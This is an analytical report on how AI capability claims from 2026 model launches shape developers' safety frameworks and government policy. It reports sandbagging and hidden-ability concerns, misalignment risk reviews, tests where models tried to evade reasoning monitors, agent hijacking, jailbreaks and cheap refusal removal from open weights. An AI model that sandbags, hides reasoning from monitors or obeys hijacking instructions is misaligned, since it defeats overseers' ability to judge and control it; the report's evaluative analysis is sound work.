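Outside evaluators make errors too. When Artificial Analysis updated its index the day after the Astra launch, it corrected answer keys in a test of long documents. It also changed a coding test so that correct programs would no longer risk failing for being slow. Both faults could have affected the launch-day scores. Vals AI also revises old scores as it reruns its tests, so two people who quote it a month apart may give different figures for the same model.

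Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to publish results on launch day. On 3 September OpenAI was releasing Astra only to a limited set of organisations, and Willison wrote that he would say more once he had access. Artificial Analysis published its results that day, and OpenAI's launch table already included them, so the evaluator must have had the model earlier. This gave readers an outside opinion when they most needed one. But unless the law requires an audit, a developer can refuse early access next time or allow too little time for testing, as with the short window ARC Prize had for Claude Opus 5.

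Waiting for the public release removes that dependence, but the model may be replaced before the rerun is finished. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the replacement scored four points higher on its index. A careful two-week rerun of GPT-6 Sol would have ended after OpenAI had replaced the model. By November OpenAI had also launched a successor to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and Artificial Analysis had marked Astra as deprecated and cut back its regular tests of it.

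A closed model can also change under the same name. *GardenBench* ran its tests daily from 17 to 31 August 2026 and found that the three best models often swapped places. Some of that is chance, since each question is worth about a point. But in a trial run in July, the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to fall within days, and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model after release. A tester who gets a low score in such a week can't tell whether the launch claim was wrong or the model got worse.

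Dated versions that stay available for a year would solve most of this. For models with downloadable weights, anyone can keep a copy and repeat the test later. But the test may no longer be useful by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure in public models.

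## Using capability claims in safety decisions

Developers' safety teams also rely on capability scores. The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company must then add. A score can therefore delay a launch or limit what customers may do with a model. Safety teams need to know the most that anyone could get a model to do, while buyers mostly care how it performs in ordinary use.

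### From a test result to a release

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model goes through four steps:

1. Testers look for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They try to match what a determined attacker could achieve, so they use the model's highest settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best harness they have.
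2. OpenAI compares the results with two capability thresholds. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier. At "Critical", it could open up new ones. The thresholds describe abilities in the real world, so a high score on an automated test usually leads to a closer study by experts.
3. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.
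4. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation. As OpenAI explained when it updated the framework, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Apart from the board committee, everyone with a say in the decision works for the company that wants to launch the model.

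Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, which should give the company time to prepare before a model reaches that level. Once a model reaches it, an internal governance body must accept a written argument that the model is safe before general release.

Anthropic used to work in much the same way. In February 2026, it moved to version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies heavily on periodic risk reports. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It runs to 186 pages, covers February to July and rates four kinds of threat, according to a blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but the report's main conclusions are judgements about the combined risk from its models, including some it has not released.

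### How a rival's release can change the rules

All three companies allow a rival's conduct to change their own duties. OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If a rival releases a model with an ability at the High or Critical level and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

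Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it leads the AI race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, according to Time magazine. Both promises depend on what rivals do, so a rival that took the lead could free Anthropic from the duty to delay.

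Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. One company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause first.

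Under these clauses, a safety decision depends partly on a rival's launch claims, which are a poor basis for it. Which model leads can depend on the test. Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index and tied with it on a later one. To confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, OpenAI would need to know which version the rival tested, which harness it used, and what the released product refuses to do.

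### Why a company may want a low score

A developer that wants high scores for marketing can still benefit from a low score against a safety threshold, because crossing the threshold brings delays, extra computing and restrictions on use. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and slowed the model's development when it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The company also acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

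In cybersecurity, the same skill is both a selling point and a danger. OpenAI advertises Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench near the top of its launch page, and further down it cites Astra's cyber ability as the reason for extra checks that can interrupt customers' work.

A danger rating can also be good publicity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and announces the Critical rating in the next sentence. But publicity is unlikely to have been the main motive, because the rating also had serious downsides for OpenAI.

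Outsiders are more likely to catch an exaggerated product score than an understated danger score, because customers and competitors can rerun a product test with ordinary access, while few people can rerun a danger test that needs a version of the model without safeguards. Competitors also gain little by proving that a rival's model is more capable than its developer admits.

### The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

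A product table and a risk assessment may need different numbers. OpenAI has two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer ExploitBench, for example, 5.5% and 11.5%, and the higher one came from a reasoning level that is not on sale. OpenAI told Forlini that the figures on its launch page should represent "available model performance", and by that standard the table should not include the 11.5% score.

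For a risk assessment, 11.5% is the better figure because it shows what the same model can do with more reasoning. That matters if OpenAI later sells that setting, its own staff use it, or someone steals the model. The framework also calls for testing at the highest settings. If a company had set an alert at 10% on this test, Sol would have triggered it at the higher reasoning level but not at the lower one.

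The choice also affects how big an advance Astra appears to be. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times its higher one. Using the lower score therefore makes Astra easier to market, even if the reason for using it is sound.

But neither figure is quite right for customers, who would not face the 300-turn limit that OpenAI blames for the 5.5%. A run without that limit, at the highest reasoning level customers can buy, would give a better figure for the product.

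A company can publish both a model's score at the highest setting customers can buy and its highest score in any test with safeguards off, as long as it clearly labels which is which. It should not use the first score to argue that the model is safe, or the second to promise customers a level of performance.

### What a low score can rule out

A single success can show that a model has an ability, but a model that has the ability may still fail if testers use a poor harness, allow too little reasoning or test a version that refuses. Switching on two memory settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If those games had measured a dangerous skill, the lower score would have been falsely reassuring.

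Attackers may also make more attempts than testers. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes 50 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

A model may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The limitations Anthropic lists in its August report include the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Allowing more time for a test does not solve either problem.

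As a precaution, a company can set its alert threshold well below the score it considers dangerous. If better elicitation could plausibly double a score, a company that considers 40% dangerous should start preparing at 20%. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow this reasoning, but a company still has to estimate how much its tests understate a model's capabilities.

Once a model has saturated an easy test, the test cannot support a claim that the model is below a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic had this problem in August, when its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated.

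### Whether evaluation reports support their conclusions

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued on LessWrong that reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly do not support the companies' safety claims. The companies published scores on dangerous-capability tests, some high, but usually did not explain why those scores meant the models were safe. He also thought weak elicitation had made the scores too low.

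In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a checklist called STREAM to examine the same three companies' reports from that spring more systematically. They looked only at how the companies reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge. None of the reports fully described the elicitation, included an example question or specified a result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

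OpenAI's report on o3 shows why such details matter. It includes a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which a model must work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better than o1 at this kind of work.

SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two models may therefore have tied in OpenAI's report because both scored about as high as the easier version allowed.

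OpenAI had concluded that o3 was below the High threshold in every category. The harder test does not disprove that, since a score of 44% does not mean that a model can help a novice make a weapon, and OpenAI had run other tests. But it removes one reason to think the risk had not grown since o1. If OpenAI had committed in advance to investigating more closely after, for example, a five-point gain over o1, readers could have seen that the choice of test format determined whether it had to investigate. By June 2025, according to OpenAI, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it was strengthening its safeguards.

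In OpenAI's defence, it stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had also clearly explained a similar change of format for another biology test.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of SecureBio's test than Gemini did. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that Gemini is safe because it knows less than experts do, an argument companies can often make about their models.

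Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so a reader can't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. With only 33 questions, a score of 50% would have a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing the paper. They acknowledge that some of their judgements were subjective and that developers share further details privately with outside bodies such as government institutes. The public cannot judge the tests from an incomplete report, though the tests themselves may still have been sound. But the three reports were among the most detailed available, so those of other companies probably gave readers less information.

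### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the nonprofit that also tested Sol, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments with access to non-public material. It has repeatedly agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examines Anthropic's February claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the automated tests had saturated, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do the work, the result would be compatible with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

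METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review to cover the changes.

The October 2026 review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that "low" was right for Anthropic's models as of July.

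A company can argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe because it isn't capable enough, because it has no inclination to, or because safeguards would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

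Anthropic's own claims show how hard it is to rule out misalignment. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It gives four arguments, and concludes from two of them that this is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent. If each argument alone would halve the odds, four independent arguments would reduce them to one-sixteenth of their original value. But if all four rest on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model would misbehave in tests, together they could do little more than halve the odds.

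METR's agreement with Anthropic may not last long, because it relies mainly on the argument that the models have limited capabilities, which weakens as models become more capable. That argument would also be wrong if poor elicitation or sandbagging made the capability tests understate what the models could do.

Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal risk report for their October review, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

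METR had much more access when it returned to the subject of automated research in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before serious danger. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so a claim that a model is below the threshold means little unless it specifies the policy version.

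This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on most of the important evidence.

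### Astra's "Critical" rating

Whereas Anthropic had to argue that something was absent, OpenAI claimed that Astra had a dangerous ability, and it began to act before it was sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes plans for more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI was also responding to a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach had arisen from one of OpenAI's own model evaluations.

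On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. This means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

The best-known score is weak evidence for this rating because ExploitBench uses known vulnerabilities, so even 100% does not show that a model can find new ones. The expert assessments that OpenAI describes on its launch page are closer to the definition. With its production safeguards off, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened browsers. It also wrote exploits that gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems. During the newer ExploitBench test, it found and used two more unknown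 flaws. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated network supported the rating.

OpenAI's rating is therefore better supported than Anthropic's low-risk conclusion, although the two concern different threats. A working exploit is direct evidence of an ability, and the software's maintainers can confirm the flaw. No similar evidence could show that a model has no hidden aims.

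The Critical rating doesn't show that releasing Astra was safe. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to do serious harm, so it had to rely on safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse advanced cyber tasks and uses automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised behaviour. In tests that asked the models to evade such monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, though OpenAI thinks Astra still struggles to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

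OpenAI also believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It bases this on tests run afterwards, when it already knew what the safeguards had to catch. A test against attacks that the defenders have not seen would be stronger evidence.

The safeguards can also change after the rating. At launch, OpenAI planned to loosen Astra's restrictions for some security work within weeks, through a programme called Daybreak. Someone assessing the risk later would need to know which restrictions still applied and to whom.

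## Using capability claims in public policy

Legislators and officials often learn of a launch claim through a news story, a briefing or another agency's advisory, and these tend to leave out conditions that the developer stated in a footnote. Unlike a company's safety team, legislators and officials usually can't order another test when a score looks doubtful.

### How a claim reaches government

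| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings and reports | Legislators or agencies cite a result as fact | Two House committees cited an American developer's test of a Chinese model |
| Briefings | Companies describe their results to officials, often in private | The same committees consulted leading AI developers |
| Market shocks | Investors react to a claim, and officials react to the investors | Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek launched R1 |
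| Forecasts | Forecasters use scores to predict what AI will do, and planners use the predictions | RAND reviewed such forecasts for US policymakers |
| Rules | A law requires a test | The EU's AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems |

Think tanks often pass figures from one of these stages to the next. In 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that Chinese models threaten US security. According to the Chinese digest 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), CNAS cited scores of about 50% to 56% on SWE-bench Pro, within five to ten points of leading American models, as a sign that Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning. But SWE-bench Pro consists of software repairs. A model that does well on it may also be good at planning operations, but that would need a separate test.

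Forecasts can tie a decision to a capability claim more directly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reviewing their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. This is sensible, but governments should also name the test and the tester in advance. Otherwise, a launch announcement alone could trigger a review. Rules, by contrast, can keep a test in use after its flaws are known. Branford and Kraft point out that the EU's AI Act makes market access depend on measured accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and argue that benchmarks that become standards in this way come to be accepted as truth.

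To show that a claim influenced policy, an analyst needs a dated official document that relies on it, because timing alone is not enough. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation that two House committees opened in April 2026 into American companies' use of Chinese models, starting with letters to those companies. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and warned of its hacking ability that same month, but the report's description of the investigation does not connect its start to the model.

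Sometimes the document exists but the public can't read it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) links to a report on a lawsuit over the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. The government withheld all 60 pages of records it found, including a seven-page voluntary framework dated 31 July 2026. The framework may rely on claims about Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't tell from its date whether it does.

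### DeepSeek's cost and performance

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and claimed that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which R1 was built, put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the figure as the cost of building R1, although it also excluded the further training that turned V3 into R1.

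On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. That day, President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry and welcomed the idea of getting similar results for less money. The cost claim had therefore reached the top of government within a week, though his remarks do not show that any particular policy relied on it.

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, later evaluated DeepSeek's models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan required federal evaluations of foreign AI systems. That requirement is a documented reason for the test, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek's January claims led to the requirement.

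CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

CAISI tested different claims from the ones DeepSeek made in January. DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1. The American models in CAISI's evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, all of which came out after R1. R1 could have matched o1 in January and still trailed GPT-5 later that year, so CAISI's results don't refute the January claims.

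The two cost claims also measure different things. DeepSeek's $5.576 million was for training. CAISI measured the cost of use, and BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best at comparable performance. Comparisons of the cost of use can also conflict. According to 虎嗅网, CNAS found Chinese models priced up to 17 times less than similar American ones. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per task if it needs many more tokens or attempts. An official who calls Chinese AI "cheaper" should therefore specify whether that means cheaper to train, per token or per task.

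CAISI's security results were more worrying for someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek. Malicious instructions were 12 times as likely to hijack an agent running on R1-0528 as one running on an American model. In another test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results are good evidence against using those DeepSeek models without extra protection, but they do not support a conclusion about all foreign AI, because every foreign model tested came from DeepSeek.

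CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models more quickly. In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint test of its hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes did not name. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows 95% ranges on its chart of ExploitBench scores and labels the whole assessment preliminary.

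This was a good example of a fast official check, but its result could not support a lasting claim about Chinese AI. In August another Chinese company, Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 and claimed that it outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. An official who cited K3's score in early August as evidence that China was far behind in hacking would have had to reconsider within weeks.

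### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had something similar. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

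Mythos Preview's success on the UK AI Security Institute's small test network supports the claim that it could carry out a long attack. But the network was weakly defended, so the result is poor evidence of how the model would do against a well-run bank. It also can't show that Mythos Preview was the first model anywhere with this ability, since other developers had unreleased models that the institute may not have seen.

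The claim appears in the US House chairmen's November report on Chinese AI. To show how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, the chairmen compare it with Mythos Preview, which they describe as a model "deemed too dangerous for general release". Anthropic made that judgement about its own product, and the chairmen used it as a standard for judging GLM-5.3.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which is some evidence that it believed its warning and weaker evidence that the warning was right. But restricting a model can also bring publicity and give the developer time to improve its safeguards.

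The figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities doesn't distinguish trivial flaws from those that let an attacker take over a machine, or show how many of the flaws existing tools would have found. The total may still be the right number for a policy on the speed of software repairs, because maintainers have to deal with every report. The number of working exploits is more useful for a policy on the danger from attackers.

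*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview produced exploits in 56 of 410 attempts, or about 14%. That success rate would be low for a product, but it is high for a weapon because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance, an attacker would have a 78% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The model may succeed repeatedly against some targets and never against others, so officials should also ask how many different targets it broke.

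### Anthropic's lattice papers

Experts reviewed Anthropic's next major security claim before publication. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results by Claude on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions to protect data. Governments and companies are adopting it because a large quantum computer could break the older systems that now protect most internet traffic. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency.

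The most prominent result is a quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems that takes quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows roughly like 2^((log n)^c), where n is the size of the problem and c is a constant. For large n, this is far fewer than the 2^(kn) steps of an exponential attack, where k is another constant, but it may not be fewer at the sizes people use. The table shows this with invented constants.

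| Size of problem (n) | Exponential attack, 2^(0.3n) steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, 2^((log₂ n)³) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 2^154 | 2^729 |
| 1,024 | about 2^307 | 2^1,000 |
| 8,192 | about 2^2,458 | 2^2,197 |

In this example, the new attack is impractically slow at the first two sizes and becomes faster than the old one only at some size above 4,096. A headline that AI had found a much faster attack would be false for anyone using a system of size 512, although it would be true in the mathematician's sense.

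The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an outside panel, assessed the real attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several of its members had received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The group found that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. But if the standards were scaled up, their security against quantum attacks would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

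The next day, Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits, reached the same practical conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic itself saw no real-world risk to today's security. This agreement between the company, the panel and an outside firm made it much easier for officials to respond proportionately.

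The panel still expects improvements to the attack and doesn't know whether they will make the standards in use easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new systems, because existing ones can be broken with far fewer quantum resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace a scheme quickly.

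Part of the reassurance depends on Anthropic's statement to the panel that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. A failed search is harder to check than a proof because its value depends on how hard and how long the model searched. The panel has a better reason for confidence in unstructured lattices, since some of the other results strengthen their theoretical foundation.

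In its 3 December response, NIST (2026) names Anthropic's results and says that it has assessed them and remains confident in its standards. This meets the standard of proof for influence on policy. NIST also tells organisations to aggressively accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with critical systems, and calls for new projections in light of rapid advances in AI.

That second part of the response is harder to trace to Anthropic, because NIST's opening sentence also cites a report from the National Security Agency (NSA). In the same week, US officials called for a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA's appeal. Britain's cybersecurity agency says the unpublished discoveries are separate from Anthropic's work.

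The confidence NIST expresses in the statement covers the research that Anthropic reported, so analysts should not use it to dismiss the unpublished discoveries. Nor should they cite the NSA's urgency as proof that Claude had broken the new standards. The sensible action is the same in both cases, but the reasons differ.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report on Chinese open-weight models. They want Congress to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Their argument depends partly on how capable the models are.

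In their foreword, the chairmen cite a September finding by an unnamed American AI developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The date and content match the post by Fasano and colleagues, so the developer is almost certainly Anthropic. Readers should know this because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's.

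The chairmen also cite NIST, whose CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. That finding is independent of Anthropic but narrower. It ranks GLM-5.3 only among models that anyone can download, so it does not by itself show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

Zhipu also made strong claims at launch. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The agreement between Zhipu and Anthropic is weaker support than it looks because both companies benefit if people think the model is powerful. Zhipu gains customers, and Anthropic gains support for restrictions on a competitor.

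The best available comparison supports the word "comparable". Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent.

Results from other outside tests are more mixed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's. Doubling shows rapid progress, but the level GLM-5.3 reached depends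 on how capable its predecessor was.

The chairmen conclude that nobody can assume any longer that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. By this measure the six-month lag still existed, but "safely" no longer holds. If a model was too dangerous to release in April, a freely available equivalent in September is dangerous even though the leading models have improved since. This argument supports the chairmen's concern better than a claim that the lag has vanished, and it fits both sets of evidence.

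The chairmen used a ranking for general ability. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This supports the finding that American companies lack a strong open-weight alternative at home. It gives weaker support to the phrase "near-frontier performance", which compares Chinese models with the best closed ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 in October, when the tests changed.

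Some of the other evidence concerns adoption. Over a year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models, and Airbnb uses customised Qwen models from Alibaba in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. This is good evidence that the models are useful and cheap enough for businesses, but it doesn't show how well they can attack a network.

GLM-5.3's safeguards may matter more than its exact rank. According to the House report, someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases without altering the model. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models in the study. This is again Anthropic's test of a rival, but GLM-5.3's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the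 tests on that model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the alarm exceeds the evidence. In Blanco's summary, Lambert argues that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. Lambert is right that test results don't show how often attacks happen. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a month is a short time to discover and trace an intrusion. The chairmen cite a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That case is evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it doesn't show that they need one as capable as GLM-5.3.

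Some of the evidence can't be checked this way. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the chairmen drew on classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. This material could strengthen their case. An analyst without access to it can only say that the published evidence supports serious concern about GLM-5.3 and gives weaker support to a general claim about Chinese models.

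### False alarms and missed dangers

Believing an exaggerated claim can do harm. A ban on a useful model forces companies to replace it, and DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. If officials had mistaken the lattice result for a break of ML-KEM, organisations might have stopped adopting it and kept using older systems for longer, though a quantum computer could break those more easily. A false alarm can therefore increase the danger it warns about, and it also makes people less willing to act on the next warning.

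Missing a real danger can be worse, especially when nobody can undo the harm. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Someone who records encrypted data today may be able to read it years later, and moving to better encryption afterwards won't protect that copy.

Officials may reasonably act on a claim they think is probably false if the precaution costs much less than the loss it could prevent. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the claim is true. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C/L. If the precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million, the threshold is 5%. Waiting until experts are 95% sure would be a mistake if the danger could arrive in the meantime.

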